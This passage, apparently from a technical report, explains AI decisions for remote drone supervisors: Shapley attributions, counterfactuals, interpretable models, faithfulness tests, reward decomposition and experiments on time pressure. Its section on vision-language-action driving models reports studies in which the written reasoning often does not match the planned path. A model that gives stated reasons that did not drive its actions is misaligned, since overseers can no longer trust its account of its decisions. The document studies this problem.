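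Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, solved a problem of the same form in 1953, when he asked how players who earn more together than apart should divide their winnings. His answer was to let the players join one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. For the drone there are two orders:

| Order | Wind adds | Battery adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wind first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
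| Battery first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two values sum to 0.60, the whole rise. Each input has received its own separate effect plus half of the joint 0.30.

With more inputs the principle is the same. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the general formula for the value of input i among n inputs:

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

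S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The function v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The last bracket is what input i adds when the inputs in S are already present, and the fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", is the family of software methods that applies this idea to machine learning.

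The result describes the model's arithmetic and does not predict what a repair would achieve. The battery's value is 0.25, but fitting a sound battery would lower the predicted risk by 0.40, from 0.70 to 0.30. That prediction matches the real risk only if the model has learned how batteries and wind affect a flight.

### What counts as a usual value

A model generally can't run with an input missing, so "without the wind" has to mean "with some other wind". The choice of that other value, the baseline, can change how much of the risk is attributed to each input. Suppose the company operates on a coast where strong wind is usual and serves as the baseline. For the same model and flight, the starting risk is then 0.30, so the battery accounts for the whole rise of 0.40 and the wind for none of it.

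Software often averages over a sample of past flights, called background data, instead of using one baseline. If half of those flights had strong wind and all had sound batteries, the starting risk would be 0.20, halfway between 0.10 and 0.30. Working through the two orders again gives the wind 0.175 and the battery 0.325. The battery is now the main cause, because half of the background flights had strong wind too.

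None of these answers is wrong, because each compares today's flight with a different baseline: a calm day, a typical day on the coast, or a mixture. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises reporting the baseline with the attribution. The drone's screen could show "Compared with a calm day: wind +35 points, battery +25". A message that gives only the shares, 58% wind and 42% battery, omits the baseline used to calculate them.

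Another choice arises when inputs are related. Cold weather may bring both strong wind and weak batteries, so replacing one without the other creates rare combinations that the model has had little training on. Software can instead estimate likely values for the missing inputs from the known ones. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, and conclude that every such method depends on assumptions of this kind. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5.

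### What the calculation costs

Two inputs need four runs of the model, one for each combination. The number doubles with every further input, so 10 inputs need 1,024 runs and 20 need more than a million. Boetius and colleagues found that the standard exact program handled about a million combinations in 9 seconds but ran out of memory on anything larger. Their own method proves upper and lower limits for whole groups of combinations at once, and reached exact values for 33 million combinations in a little over five minutes. Some kinds of model have a structure that avoids the problem. For example, exact values are quick to compute for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions.

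For neural networks, most users accept an estimate from a random sample of combinations. In the same tests, 100 repeated estimates on one dataset took 346 seconds, or about 3.5 seconds each. A smaller sample is faster, but *ESENSC* (2026) reports that it is usually less accurate. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same flight can produce slightly different reasons, and a user can't tell from a single estimate how far off it is.

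Whether this matters to a supervisor with 12 seconds depends on how fast the model runs. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) timed a small neural network in a mobile phone network, where a prediction took 5 milliseconds and SHAP with 16 samples would have added an estimated 15. The total of 20 milliseconds is too slow for a radio controller, but a human reader would not notice the delay. Larger models take much longer. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the fastest generative model on a small onboard computer needed about 4 seconds for each drone decision, and another needed about 17. If an attribution required 16 further runs at 4 seconds each, the reason would arrive more than a minute after the decision. The drone would have to send the computation elsewhere, use a faster method, or send the decision without a reason.

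### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision and looks for the nearest situation in which it would have been different. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ in Ω

Here x is the actual flight, x′ is an altered one, f is the output to be reversed (divert or continue), d is the distance between the two flights, and Ω is the set of flights that could occur. If d is the number of altered inputs, the search starts with flights that differ in only one input. With a sound battery, the risk falls only to 0.30, above the limit of 0.25, and the drone still diverts. With the wind at its usual value, the risk falls to 0.20 and the drone continues to the garden, so this flight is the counterfactual.

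The attribution assigned the battery 0.25 of the rise, but in this table the battery doesn't affect whether the drone diverts. The drone diverts in strong wind with either battery and never in the usual wind. Both explanations are correct, because the attribution explains the prediction and the counterfactual explains the decision. A supervisor who confuses them might ground the drone to replace its battery, then see it divert again on the next windy day.

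Real wind speeds vary continuously, so the answer can be more precise. If the headwind is 15 metres per second, the usual value is 5, and the risk falls in a straight line between them, the risk reaches 0.25 at 6 metres per second. Software could use this calculation to produce a message such as "With a headwind below 6 m/s, the flight would have continued". Comparing a change in headwind with one in battery health requires a common scale, because there is no natural way to convert metres per second into percentage points. The designer's choice of scale can change which counterfactual is the smallest.

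*Counterfactual Training* (2026) traces the standard search technique to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who adjusted the inputs step by step to move the output towards the target. Without limits, this search may return an impossible result, such as a headwind 9 metres per second lower with the drone's airspeed and ground speed unchanged. Newer methods therefore restrict the search. Markou (2026), in *FCx*, combines firm limits set by experts in the field with looser ones that software infers from the data.

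Iakovets and colleagues measured the effect of these limits using census records for 1,000 people and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Age and sex could not change, education could move by only one level, and weekly hours could shift by at most 10. DiCE, a widely used program, ran without these rules and reversed the prediction for 74% of people, but only 4% of its answers obeyed the rules. It therefore gave a usable answer to about 31 of the 1,000 people, while a search restricted to the permitted changes found one for 240.

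The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so full compliance was guaranteed. In a smaller comparison, a random search within the same limits did equally well, so the gain came from specifying what is possible rather than from the search method. When they loosened the rules in another test, the share of people with an answer rose from 24% to 83%. A drone company would face the same choice between more counterfactuals and more believable ones, and its software would need a sensible message to display when the search fails.

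A change may be physically possible but still outside anyone's control. The supervisor can't calm the wind, but can watch for it to drop or send the drone along a sheltered street. The explanation "With a lighter parcel, the flight would have continued" is physically sound, but the supervisor can't use it until the drone is next loaded.

### Simple rules and similar flights

Another approach uses a local surrogate, a small, readable model that copies the large model's behaviour near a single case. The best-known method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the case, records the large model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original.

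If all four drone cases count equally, and wind and battery are each 1 for today's condition and 0 for the usual one, the best-fitting formula is:

risk ≈ 0.025 + 0.35 × wind + 0.25 × battery

The coefficients match the Shapley values, as they always do with two on-off inputs and equal weights. But the formula gives today's flight a risk of 0.625 instead of 0.70, because a sum can't represent two conditions that add more risk together than they do separately. If the fit ignores the flight furthest from today's, the one with both inputs at their usual values, the coefficients become 0.50 and 0.40, and the formula correctly gives today's flight a risk of 0.70. But it also gives a drone with a sound battery on a calm day an impossible risk of −0.20. The designer decides which flights count as "near", and few supervisors would know about this choice.

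A surrogate can also be a rule. The Anchors method, which *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) describes alongside LIME, searches for a short condition that is enough to keep the output the same when everything else varies. For the drone, the rule would be "strong headwind, therefore divert", whatever the state of the battery. Although this rule has the same form as the company's rule about the 0.25 limit, which the drone's software applies, it only summarises what the software tends to do and may have exceptions.

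The system can also show similar past cases, as in "Of the last ten flights with this wind and battery, seven fell short". Operators can grasp this immediately, and they may remember that one of the flights carried a much heavier parcel. But flights that seem similar because they match on wind and battery may differ in temperature, which the model might weigh more heavily. And unless the model works by comparing cases, the ten flights are evidence about the prediction rather than the reason for it.

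### Models that people can read directly

Every method described so far adds an explanation to a model that people can't read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A separate explanation can't agree with the model in every case, she reasoned, because then it could replace the model. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. She recommended using a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score, where the calculation itself is the explanation.

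Rudin argued, against the usual objection, that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Her reason was that many different models then fit the data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to predict reoffending. COMPAS could draw on more than 130 factors, but a handful of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately in data from one Florida county.

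The drone's battery forecast suits her argument. With two on-off inputs, the four-row table is the entire model, and a supervisor could keep it on a card. Shapley values would only obscure it. Even a real forecast, with perhaps a dozen measurements, might work well as a short points score. The company could easily test this by training a readable model and a neural network on the same flights and comparing their errors on new ones. It should also check the length of the readable model, since a decision tree with 500 branches could take hours to read.

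Camera images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. There is no readable rule about millions of pixels, so the model has to build its own intermediate features first. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Rudin's group tried to make those features readable with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as one bird's head with another's. The network actually uses these similar cases to reach its answer. The readable networks were up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same type, but combining several of them recovered much of the loss.

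That loss was small, but the result is old and concerns well-framed photographs of birds. It doesn't establish how much a readable model would lose on aerial video of a landing site in the rain, where developers now tend to start from large general-purpose networks. RoboJev, for example, adapts a model trained on images and text, and outputs a probability of success with no explanation.

A company can combine a neural network with a readable rule. The network could classify whether the camera image shows people on the grass, and the rule could use that result with the wind and battery figures to decide whether to reject the site. The supervisor would then see why the drone rejected Site B, but if the network had misclassified a row of bins as people, the supervisor would not see why.

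### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

When people can't read how a model works, someone has to check whether the explanation matches what produced the output. Asking users is a poor way to check. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs with a model's help. Some also saw a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to the model, and one group's maps were random and highlighted the background instead of the face. On a seven-point scale of how clear and reasonable the explanations seemed, participants gave the random maps 4.71 and the genuine ones 5.37.

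The standard alternative is a deletion test, which replaces the inputs with baseline values, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and tracks the output. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. For the drone, removing the wind first lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.20 and then to 0.10, while removing the battery first lowers it from 0.70 to 0.30 and then to 0.10. When the risk is plotted against the share of inputs removed, the area under the line is 0.30 with wind first and 0.35 with battery first. A smaller area is better, so the test supports the attribution that put wind first. An insertion test, for which a larger area is better, starts from baseline values and restores the important inputs first.

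Both tests check only the order of the factors. An explanation with the same order that gave the wind 99% of the credit would score the same as the one in the worked example, which gave it 58%.

Deletion tests also have the baseline problem. If the test replaces today's wind with the coast's usual strong wind, the prediction doesn't change, and the test favours an explanation that ranks the battery first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for an image-recognition network, replacing pixels with black, an average colour, noise and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, so anyone selling a method can choose a test that favours it. They also proved that even for the simplest linear model, replacing inputs with zeros and adding noise to them favour different methods.

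Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because the test largely measured how the network behaves on unrealistic images. An insertion test starts from an almost blank image, and Picard and colleagues found that methods earned 80% of their score while the image was still unlike anything the network had seen in training. This may help to explain why *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) found that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of a random ranking. We can't tell from the score alone whether SHAP or the test was failing badly on those datasets.

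An explanation method can also be designed to score well on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes one that optimises the insertion and deletion scores directly, which is misleading unless those scores measure faithfulness. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports an experiment that did the same and then examined the network's internal activity. Because the tests compare only inputs with outputs, a set of pixels can score well even if the network reaches the right answer from them through a different internal process than it used on the full image.

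Two checks avoid some of these problems. Researchers can scramble the model's internal settings and see whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on the model at all. Some early heat-map methods failed this check because they mostly traced the outlines in the picture. Engineers can also plant a known cause and count how often it appears in the explanation. The drone company, for example, could feed its forecasting software a false reading from the battery thermometer, large enough to trigger a diversion, and count how often the thermometer appears in the explanation. This tests only the faults engineers think to plant, but they know the right answer in advance, and it doesn't depend on a baseline.

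Turning the numbers into a sentence can introduce further errors. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025) describes a system that decides when a drone should switch from one mobile phone mast to another. SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the decision, and a language model turns the result into a short reason. The language model may add a cause that isn't in the SHAP values, so the designers propose fixed templates and human review. A deletion test on the SHAP values would not catch an invented cause, because the language model adds it after the values are calculated. Catching it requires comparing each cause in the sentence with those values. Software can do this in milliseconds if the wording comes from a template, but only unreliably if the language model writes freely.

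## How a plan or a controller is explained, and when it should speak

Shapley values and counterfactual searches explain one output at a time, such as the drone's 0.70 risk of running out of charge. But a drone makes a series of choices, and each choice changes what it measures next. If it slows down to save power, it spends longer in the headwind, so its next forecast depends partly on that choice.

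Software also chooses many actions for their later effects. A drone may use extra charge to climb for a minute because the air is calmer higher up and the rest of the flight will use less. An attribution for that moment could correctly name the headwind as the most important input but leave out the calmer air, which is the reason for the climb.

### Splitting a decision by goal

Many autonomous systems learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. For each available action, it may estimate a Q-value, the total reward it can expect from that action and everything that follows. It then picks the action with the highest Q-value. An operator cannot learn from the Q-value why the software expects that action to bring the most reward.

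Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and add them up only to choose an action:

Q(s, a) = sum over c of Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action and c is a kind of reward. Suppose the drone's software has one penalty for lost time and another for the risk of a flat battery:

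| Action | Time | Battery risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert to Site B | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Continue to the garden | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| Advantage of diverting | −3 | +7 | +4 |

Diverting scores 4 points higher because the 7 points saved on battery risk outweigh the 3 lost on time. The bottom row is a faithful explanation of the choice, since the software compared exactly these sums. It doesn't explain why continuing scores −9 for battery risk. That figure is a prediction, and explaining it requires an attribution or a similar method.

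With ten kinds of reward, the bottom row would be too long to read in a hurry. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a "minimal sufficient explanation", which keeps only the reasons that settle the choice. The software adds up the chosen action's disadvantages, then takes its advantages, largest first, until they exceed that sum. Suppose diverting also gains 1 point for noise and loses 2 for the cost of collecting the drone. The disadvantages total 5 points, and the 7 points for battery risk alone exceed that, so the display can omit noise. It then adds the largest disadvantage, time, to show what the battery advantage had to outweigh.

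A closer decision can take longer to explain, which gives the supervisor more to read. If the battery advantage were 4.5 points instead of 7, for example, the display would have to show all four reasons.

The separate values can mislead if the software learns each one independently. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way stopped in the square below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have finished the game. The agent estimated its value for gold as if it would later fetch some gold, and its value for treasure as if it would still fetch the treasure, so putting off the treasure always scored higher than taking it. Similarly, a drone's time value could be based on a direct flight to the garden and its battery value on a landing at Site B, so the display would add up values from two flights that cannot both happen.

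Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every value using the same next action, the one with the best total. They proved that the values then become correct in problems small enough for a table to hold all the values. For neural networks, they had encouraging tests but no proof.

In another demonstration, agents learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the landing pad, their choices depended mostly on bonus points that designers had added to speed up learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. An engineer could use this to correct the rewards. But the demonstrations were meant for specialists and did not include a user study. An operator who didn't design the scoring would learn little from "7 points of battery risk".

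When an explanation describes the situation the software expects, the supervisor does not have to interpret reward points. For example, a supervisor can compare "Landing at Site B with 20% charge" directly with the company's 15% minimum. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted 16 works that explain actions by the expected situation and 10 that use the expected reward.

### Why this route and not that one

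A supervisor who asks why the drone is going to Site B probably means "why Site B and not the garden?" A contrastive explanation compares the chosen plan with a particular alternative. If the supervisor names the alternative, the software can force that choice, replan the rest of the flight and compare the two plans. Otherwise it has to infer the alternative. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, use the last route the system displayed as the alternative, assuming the person still expects it.

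They sort contrastive reasons by whether they compare outcomes or the evidence behind the plan, and by whether they cover only the next destination or the whole task. For the drone, the four combinations might be:

| | Next destination | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Site B: landing in 3 minutes. Garden: 7 minutes | Expected deliveries today: 19 if the drone diverts, 18 if it continues |
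| Evidence | Headwind: 4 m/s towards Site B, 15 m/s towards the garden | Old and new wind maps of the whole district |

Luebbers and colleagues compared the four types in an online game with 91 participants, who searched a maze for treasure while simulated drones recommended where to dig. Participants who saw outcomes followed the recommended route on 83% of moves, compared with 73% for those who saw evidence and 71% for those who saw no reasons. They found an average of 8.9 pieces of treasure, while the evidence group found 7.4 and the group that saw no reasons found 6.3. When a reason appeared, the outcome group took 1.7 seconds to move, compared with 2.9 for the evidence group.

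Yet the outcome group gave the drones lower trust ratings than the evidence group did, 4.1 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale, so trust ratings and behaviour diverged here too. Comparing outcomes may not have improved anyone's judgement. The drones' advice was good, so following it more often led to more treasure, and the compliance figures don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same persuasiveness would lead people to accept poor advice from a less competent system.

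The benefit was also less clear on the turns when a reason appeared. Compliance was 56% when the reason described outcomes, 45% when it described evidence, and 49% on the equivalent turns in the group without reasons. Only the difference between outcomes and evidence was statistically significant.

They propose matching the explanation to the situation, showing outcomes when the system is likely to choose better than the person and evidence when it isn't. In their prototype for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the user's view, the type displayed depends on the drone's own confidence. That would work only if the confidence were well calibrated. An overconfident drone would display outcomes, the more persuasive type, when the supervisor most needed to look at the evidence.

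A projected path shows much of this comparison without words. In the maze game, a green line led to the recommended digging place, and when the recommendation changed, the old route stayed on the map in grey. The headset prototype shows the same contrast with coloured and grey arrows on the ground. With a projected path, a drone supervisor could see at a glance that the new route ends at a football pitch. A supervisor who only read "diverting to Site B" would need to know the site already.

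The line showing the drone's planned route is faithful if the display draws it from the coordinates the flight software will follow. It can still become outdated within seconds, because the drone replans when the wind changes. A designer might draw the committed part of the route as a solid line and the rest as a dotted one. The line shows what will happen (level 3 in the SAT model) but not why, so it helps a supervisor notice a wrong destination more than a faulty sensor.

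### Reducing a controller to rules

A controller is software that turns measurements into motor commands many times a second. Nobody could read a reason for every command, but an engineer may want a summary of how the controller behaves. Distillation provides this summary by training a small, readable model to copy the controller's output.

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, summarise a controller as IF-THEN rules. Their software samples many situations, records the controller's command in each, and fits rules that reproduce the commands. The rules are "fuzzy", so a measurement can partly satisfy several at once. For example, one rule might set a drone's thrust to 80% in a strong headwind and another to 40% in a moderate one. If a headwind of 9 metres per second counts as three-quarters strong and one-quarter moderate,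 the combined output is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%.

The rules can cover everything the controller might encounter, a particular range of conditions, or the neighbourhood of a single situation. Rules for a single neighbourhood are more exact, but feedback causes trouble because the machine soon moves out of that neighbourhood. Yin and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated pendulum that a moving cart has to balance upright. They let each set of rules take over from the controller and compared the resulting motion with the original:

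| What the rules learned from | Error in the copied force | Error in the pendulum's angle |
|---|---|---|
| The full range of situations | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Nearby situations only | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Nearby situations, then the full range as well | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| The same, then the pendulum's simulated motion | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Averaged over 50 starting positions, the rules trained only on nearby situations copied the force about 20 times more accurately than the general ones, but the pendulum motion they produced was slightly further from the original. Adding examples from the full range made the copied force less accurate but cut the error in the angle by 86%. An explanation can therefore match a controller closely at one moment and be wrong about what it will do over the next few seconds.

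The final correction requires a simulation of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers have good equations for a pendulum on a cart, but a delivery drone in gusts between buildings is much harder to simulate.

The set of rules must also be short enough to read. If each measurement is described by one of three words, such as low, medium or high, two measurements need 9 rules and 14 need almost 4.8 million, one for each combination. Yin and colleagues had 14 measurements for a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that had to steer around three obstacles. They converted the measurements into a few features, such as the direction of the nearest obstacle, and built the readable rules from the two or three most influential features. In one example, the eight resulting rules showed that the robot turned harder when an obstacle was more directly ahead.

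The rules show how sharply the robot turns but not which way, because they reproduce only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds. An engineer could use them to learn what causes a sharp turn, but a supervisor would still need a projected path to see on which side the robot will pass.

On four obstacle layouts, the fuzzy models accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, leaving at least a fifth unexplained, while LIME's simpler formulas accounted for 24% to 29%. The importance the fuzzy models assigned to each feature also correlated more strongly with that feature's measured effect, averaging 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP.

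In the last step, a language model turns the rules into a report. For the pendulum, it summarised nine rules in one paragraph, which is much easier to read than a list of forces. But according to the report, the controller pushes "right or left depending on whether the pendulum leans negatively or positively". Read in order, this means a negative lean leads to a push to the right, whereas in the rules it leads to a negative force. The two agree only if a negative force pushes right, which isn't specified in the rules. The engineer who reads these reports in the study is imaginary, so the study offers no evidence on whether a real engineer would notice the possible error.

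### When the model writes its own reasons

In the pendulum example, one program controls the machine and another describes it, but a vision-language-action model does both. It takes in camera images, writes a description or a line of reasoning, such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead", and then outputs a planned path for a car or robot. Because the text comes before the path, it looks like a record of the decision.

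In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, on 200 samples. One version was trained only on examples, and the other was trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the written reasons fitted the scene. The reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning was no better, or was worse. This suggests that the model can learn to drive better without relying on what it writes, although a single annotator's judgements are weak evidence.

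A stronger test is to change the model's written reasoning and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same but deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any rewording might change the output slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when the model received blank camera images.

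A separate check left the text unchanged and compared the direction it stated with the side on which the planned path ended. The table shows the results of both tests for three models. The percentages for changed text give its effect as a share of the effect of blank images, calculated from the distances reported in the paper.

| Model and test scenes | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Stated side matched the path |
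|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA usually went the way it had stated, but its path depended more on whether there was any text than on its content. This may be because the model also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn at the next junction, which could determine both the text and the path. The statement would then look like an explanation of why the car acts (SAT level 2) but be a reliable guide only to what it will do (level 1).

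Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Rewriting the decision moved its path more than AutoVLA's, but its unedited statements about left and right matched its path about as often as expected by chance. The paths that followed "left" and "right" ended 0.01 metres apart at the median, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on the DriveLM scenes.

Part of this gap may come from how it was measured. The published Alpamayo examples include small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. Comparing the car's path with the centre of the lane would show how much of the mismatch is real. The output of the fourth model, ORION, included a direction too rarely for this check, but telling it to do the opposite changed its path no more than a paraphrase did.

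Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera images, such as a stopped truck that the model's text had given as the reason for moving over. They prepared edited scenes for 425 objects across three models. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, which shows that the stated reasons respond to the scene. But the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre described in the new text. The paper gives an example of these mismatches but no rate.

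*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which objects in a traffic scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. For example, a green light may be why the car is moving, while a parked van is merely visible. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not plan better paths for the altered scenes. With so few models, this comparison could miss a moderate relationship, but it gives no support for judging a driving model by how well it answers questions about causes.

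Training can make the text and the path more consistent. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the scene description fits the images, whether each step of reasoning fits the one before, and whether the path fits the decision. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. The driving model's faithfulness score was 4% higher than with a leading training method and 18% higher than with training on path accuracy alone. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A model could write a consistent account and still calculate the path in some other way.

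It is therefore safer to show a supervisor the planned path than the model's sentence, because the vehicle will try to follow the path. Software can also compare the two and raise a warning if the sentence describes a left turn but the path goes right. That check would catch a contradiction, but not a plausible reason that had no influence on the path.

Developers also have a reason to remove written explanations altogether. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, but that moving the reasoning into a model's internal calculations makes it harder to verify.

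### When a message is worth the interruption

Even an explanation that gives the system's actual reason takes the operator's attention away from the other drones, and constant explanations lose their effect. Luebbers and colleagues propose that a system offer an explanation only when the expected benefit of correcting the operator's understanding outweighs the disruption.

They estimate the gain from two differences between the system's plan and the one the operator has in mind. D is the difference in expected result. If the supervisor still expects a normal delivery with a score of −2, while the software now expects −6 from diverting, D is 4. T is the difference in route. The software takes every map square that lies on one route but not on both, and adds up:

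T = sum over squares of γ^distance

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, so nearby squares count for more. With γ at 0.5 and distances in kilometres, a square 1 kilometre away adds 0.5 and one 3 kilometres away adds 0.125. In the maze game, distance was measured from the participant's position. For a remote supervisor, measuring it from the drone would make more sense.

The value of a message is the largest of three weighted amounts, and the system displays the message if that value exceeds the cost:

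value = maximum of (a × D, b × T, c × D + d × T)

display the message if value − cost > 0

Suppose the drone company sets a = 1, b = 2.5, c = 0.8, d = 1.5 and the cost at 3:

| What changes | D | T | a × D | b × T | c × D + d × T | Display a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast charge falls slightly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | No |
| The drone takes another street, with the same expected result | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.25 | Yes |
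| The drone makes a detour that costs some time | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| The drone will turn off for Site B in 3 km | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.8 | Yes |

The street change would puzzle a supervisor even though nothing is at stake. The diversion is still some distance ahead, but it matters. The detour passes only because the third amount combines two moderate differences. Designers have to tune the weights and the cost for each task, because no law of attention determines the weights. In a trial, ten graduate students rated messages timed this way as more useful than the same number sent at fixed intervals, but they were watching recordings and made no decisions themselves.

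The weakest input is the supervisor's understanding of the situation, which the software can't observe. Luebbers and colleagues assume that it matches the last message the system sent. If the supervisor missed that message while dealing with another drone, the software will treat the diversion as already known and send nothing. Asking the supervisor to acknowledge each message would reduce this risk but add another interruption. The supervisor may also have information that the software lacks, such as the time of the football match at Site B.

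The formula also doesn't account for deadlines. A system for on-the-loop supervision should count the gain only if the supervisor has time for the message, and it should raise the cost when other messages are waiting. If five drones divert at once, each message might pass the test on its own, so the software would have to rank them, perhaps putting the diversion with the nearest deadline first.

Even with these changes, the calculation measures how surprising a plan is, not how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the wind sensor fails and reports calm air while the headwind drains the battery. The drone continues towards the garden, as the supervisor expects, so D and T are both zero and no message appears. To catch that failure, the system needs another trigger, such as the battery draining faster than it should in the reported wind.

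## Laboratory experiments on AI advice with a time limit

Experiments are needed to show what people do with a message when time is short, because a formula can only estimate when the message is worth an interruption. Researchers usually recruit people online, teach them a simple task in a few minutes, and show them advice from an AI. The researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often participants accept right and wrong advice. They also assign the time limits at random or vary their order, which makes the limit the most likely cause of any difference in behaviour.

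This control makes the experiments less realistic. A mistake costs participants a small bonus at most, and few of them have ever done the task for a living. They also have to answer one question at a time, much like an operator in the loop, whereas an operator on the loop must first notice that a question needs answering. An experiment that gave people 12 seconds to judge advice about uncrewed vehicles comes closer to an operator's job, and research on pathologists under time pressure involves trained professionals. But the simpler experiments can isolate causes that are hard to separate at work, such as the time people have to look at the evidence and the time they have to think about the advice.

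### When the advice comes first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants acted as doctors to sick aliens. They applied a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms to find the best medicine. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason that named an intermediate symptom pointing to it. It chose the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best answer earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 70%.

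The limit of 60 seconds per puzzle was only a recommendation. A clock counted down, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers, but participants could still answer after that. One group saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle. Another group answered first, then saw the advice and had a recommended 20 seconds to change their answer. A third group got a random mixture of these two arrangements and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group had no AI at all.

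In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clock. Those who saw the advice first adopted 51% of the second-best and wrong recommendations without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But participants who had once worked against the clock kept up their pace after it disappeared, so the shifts without it were no longer a fair comparison. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for 20 minutes either with the clock or without it:

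| | Score without clock → with clock | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

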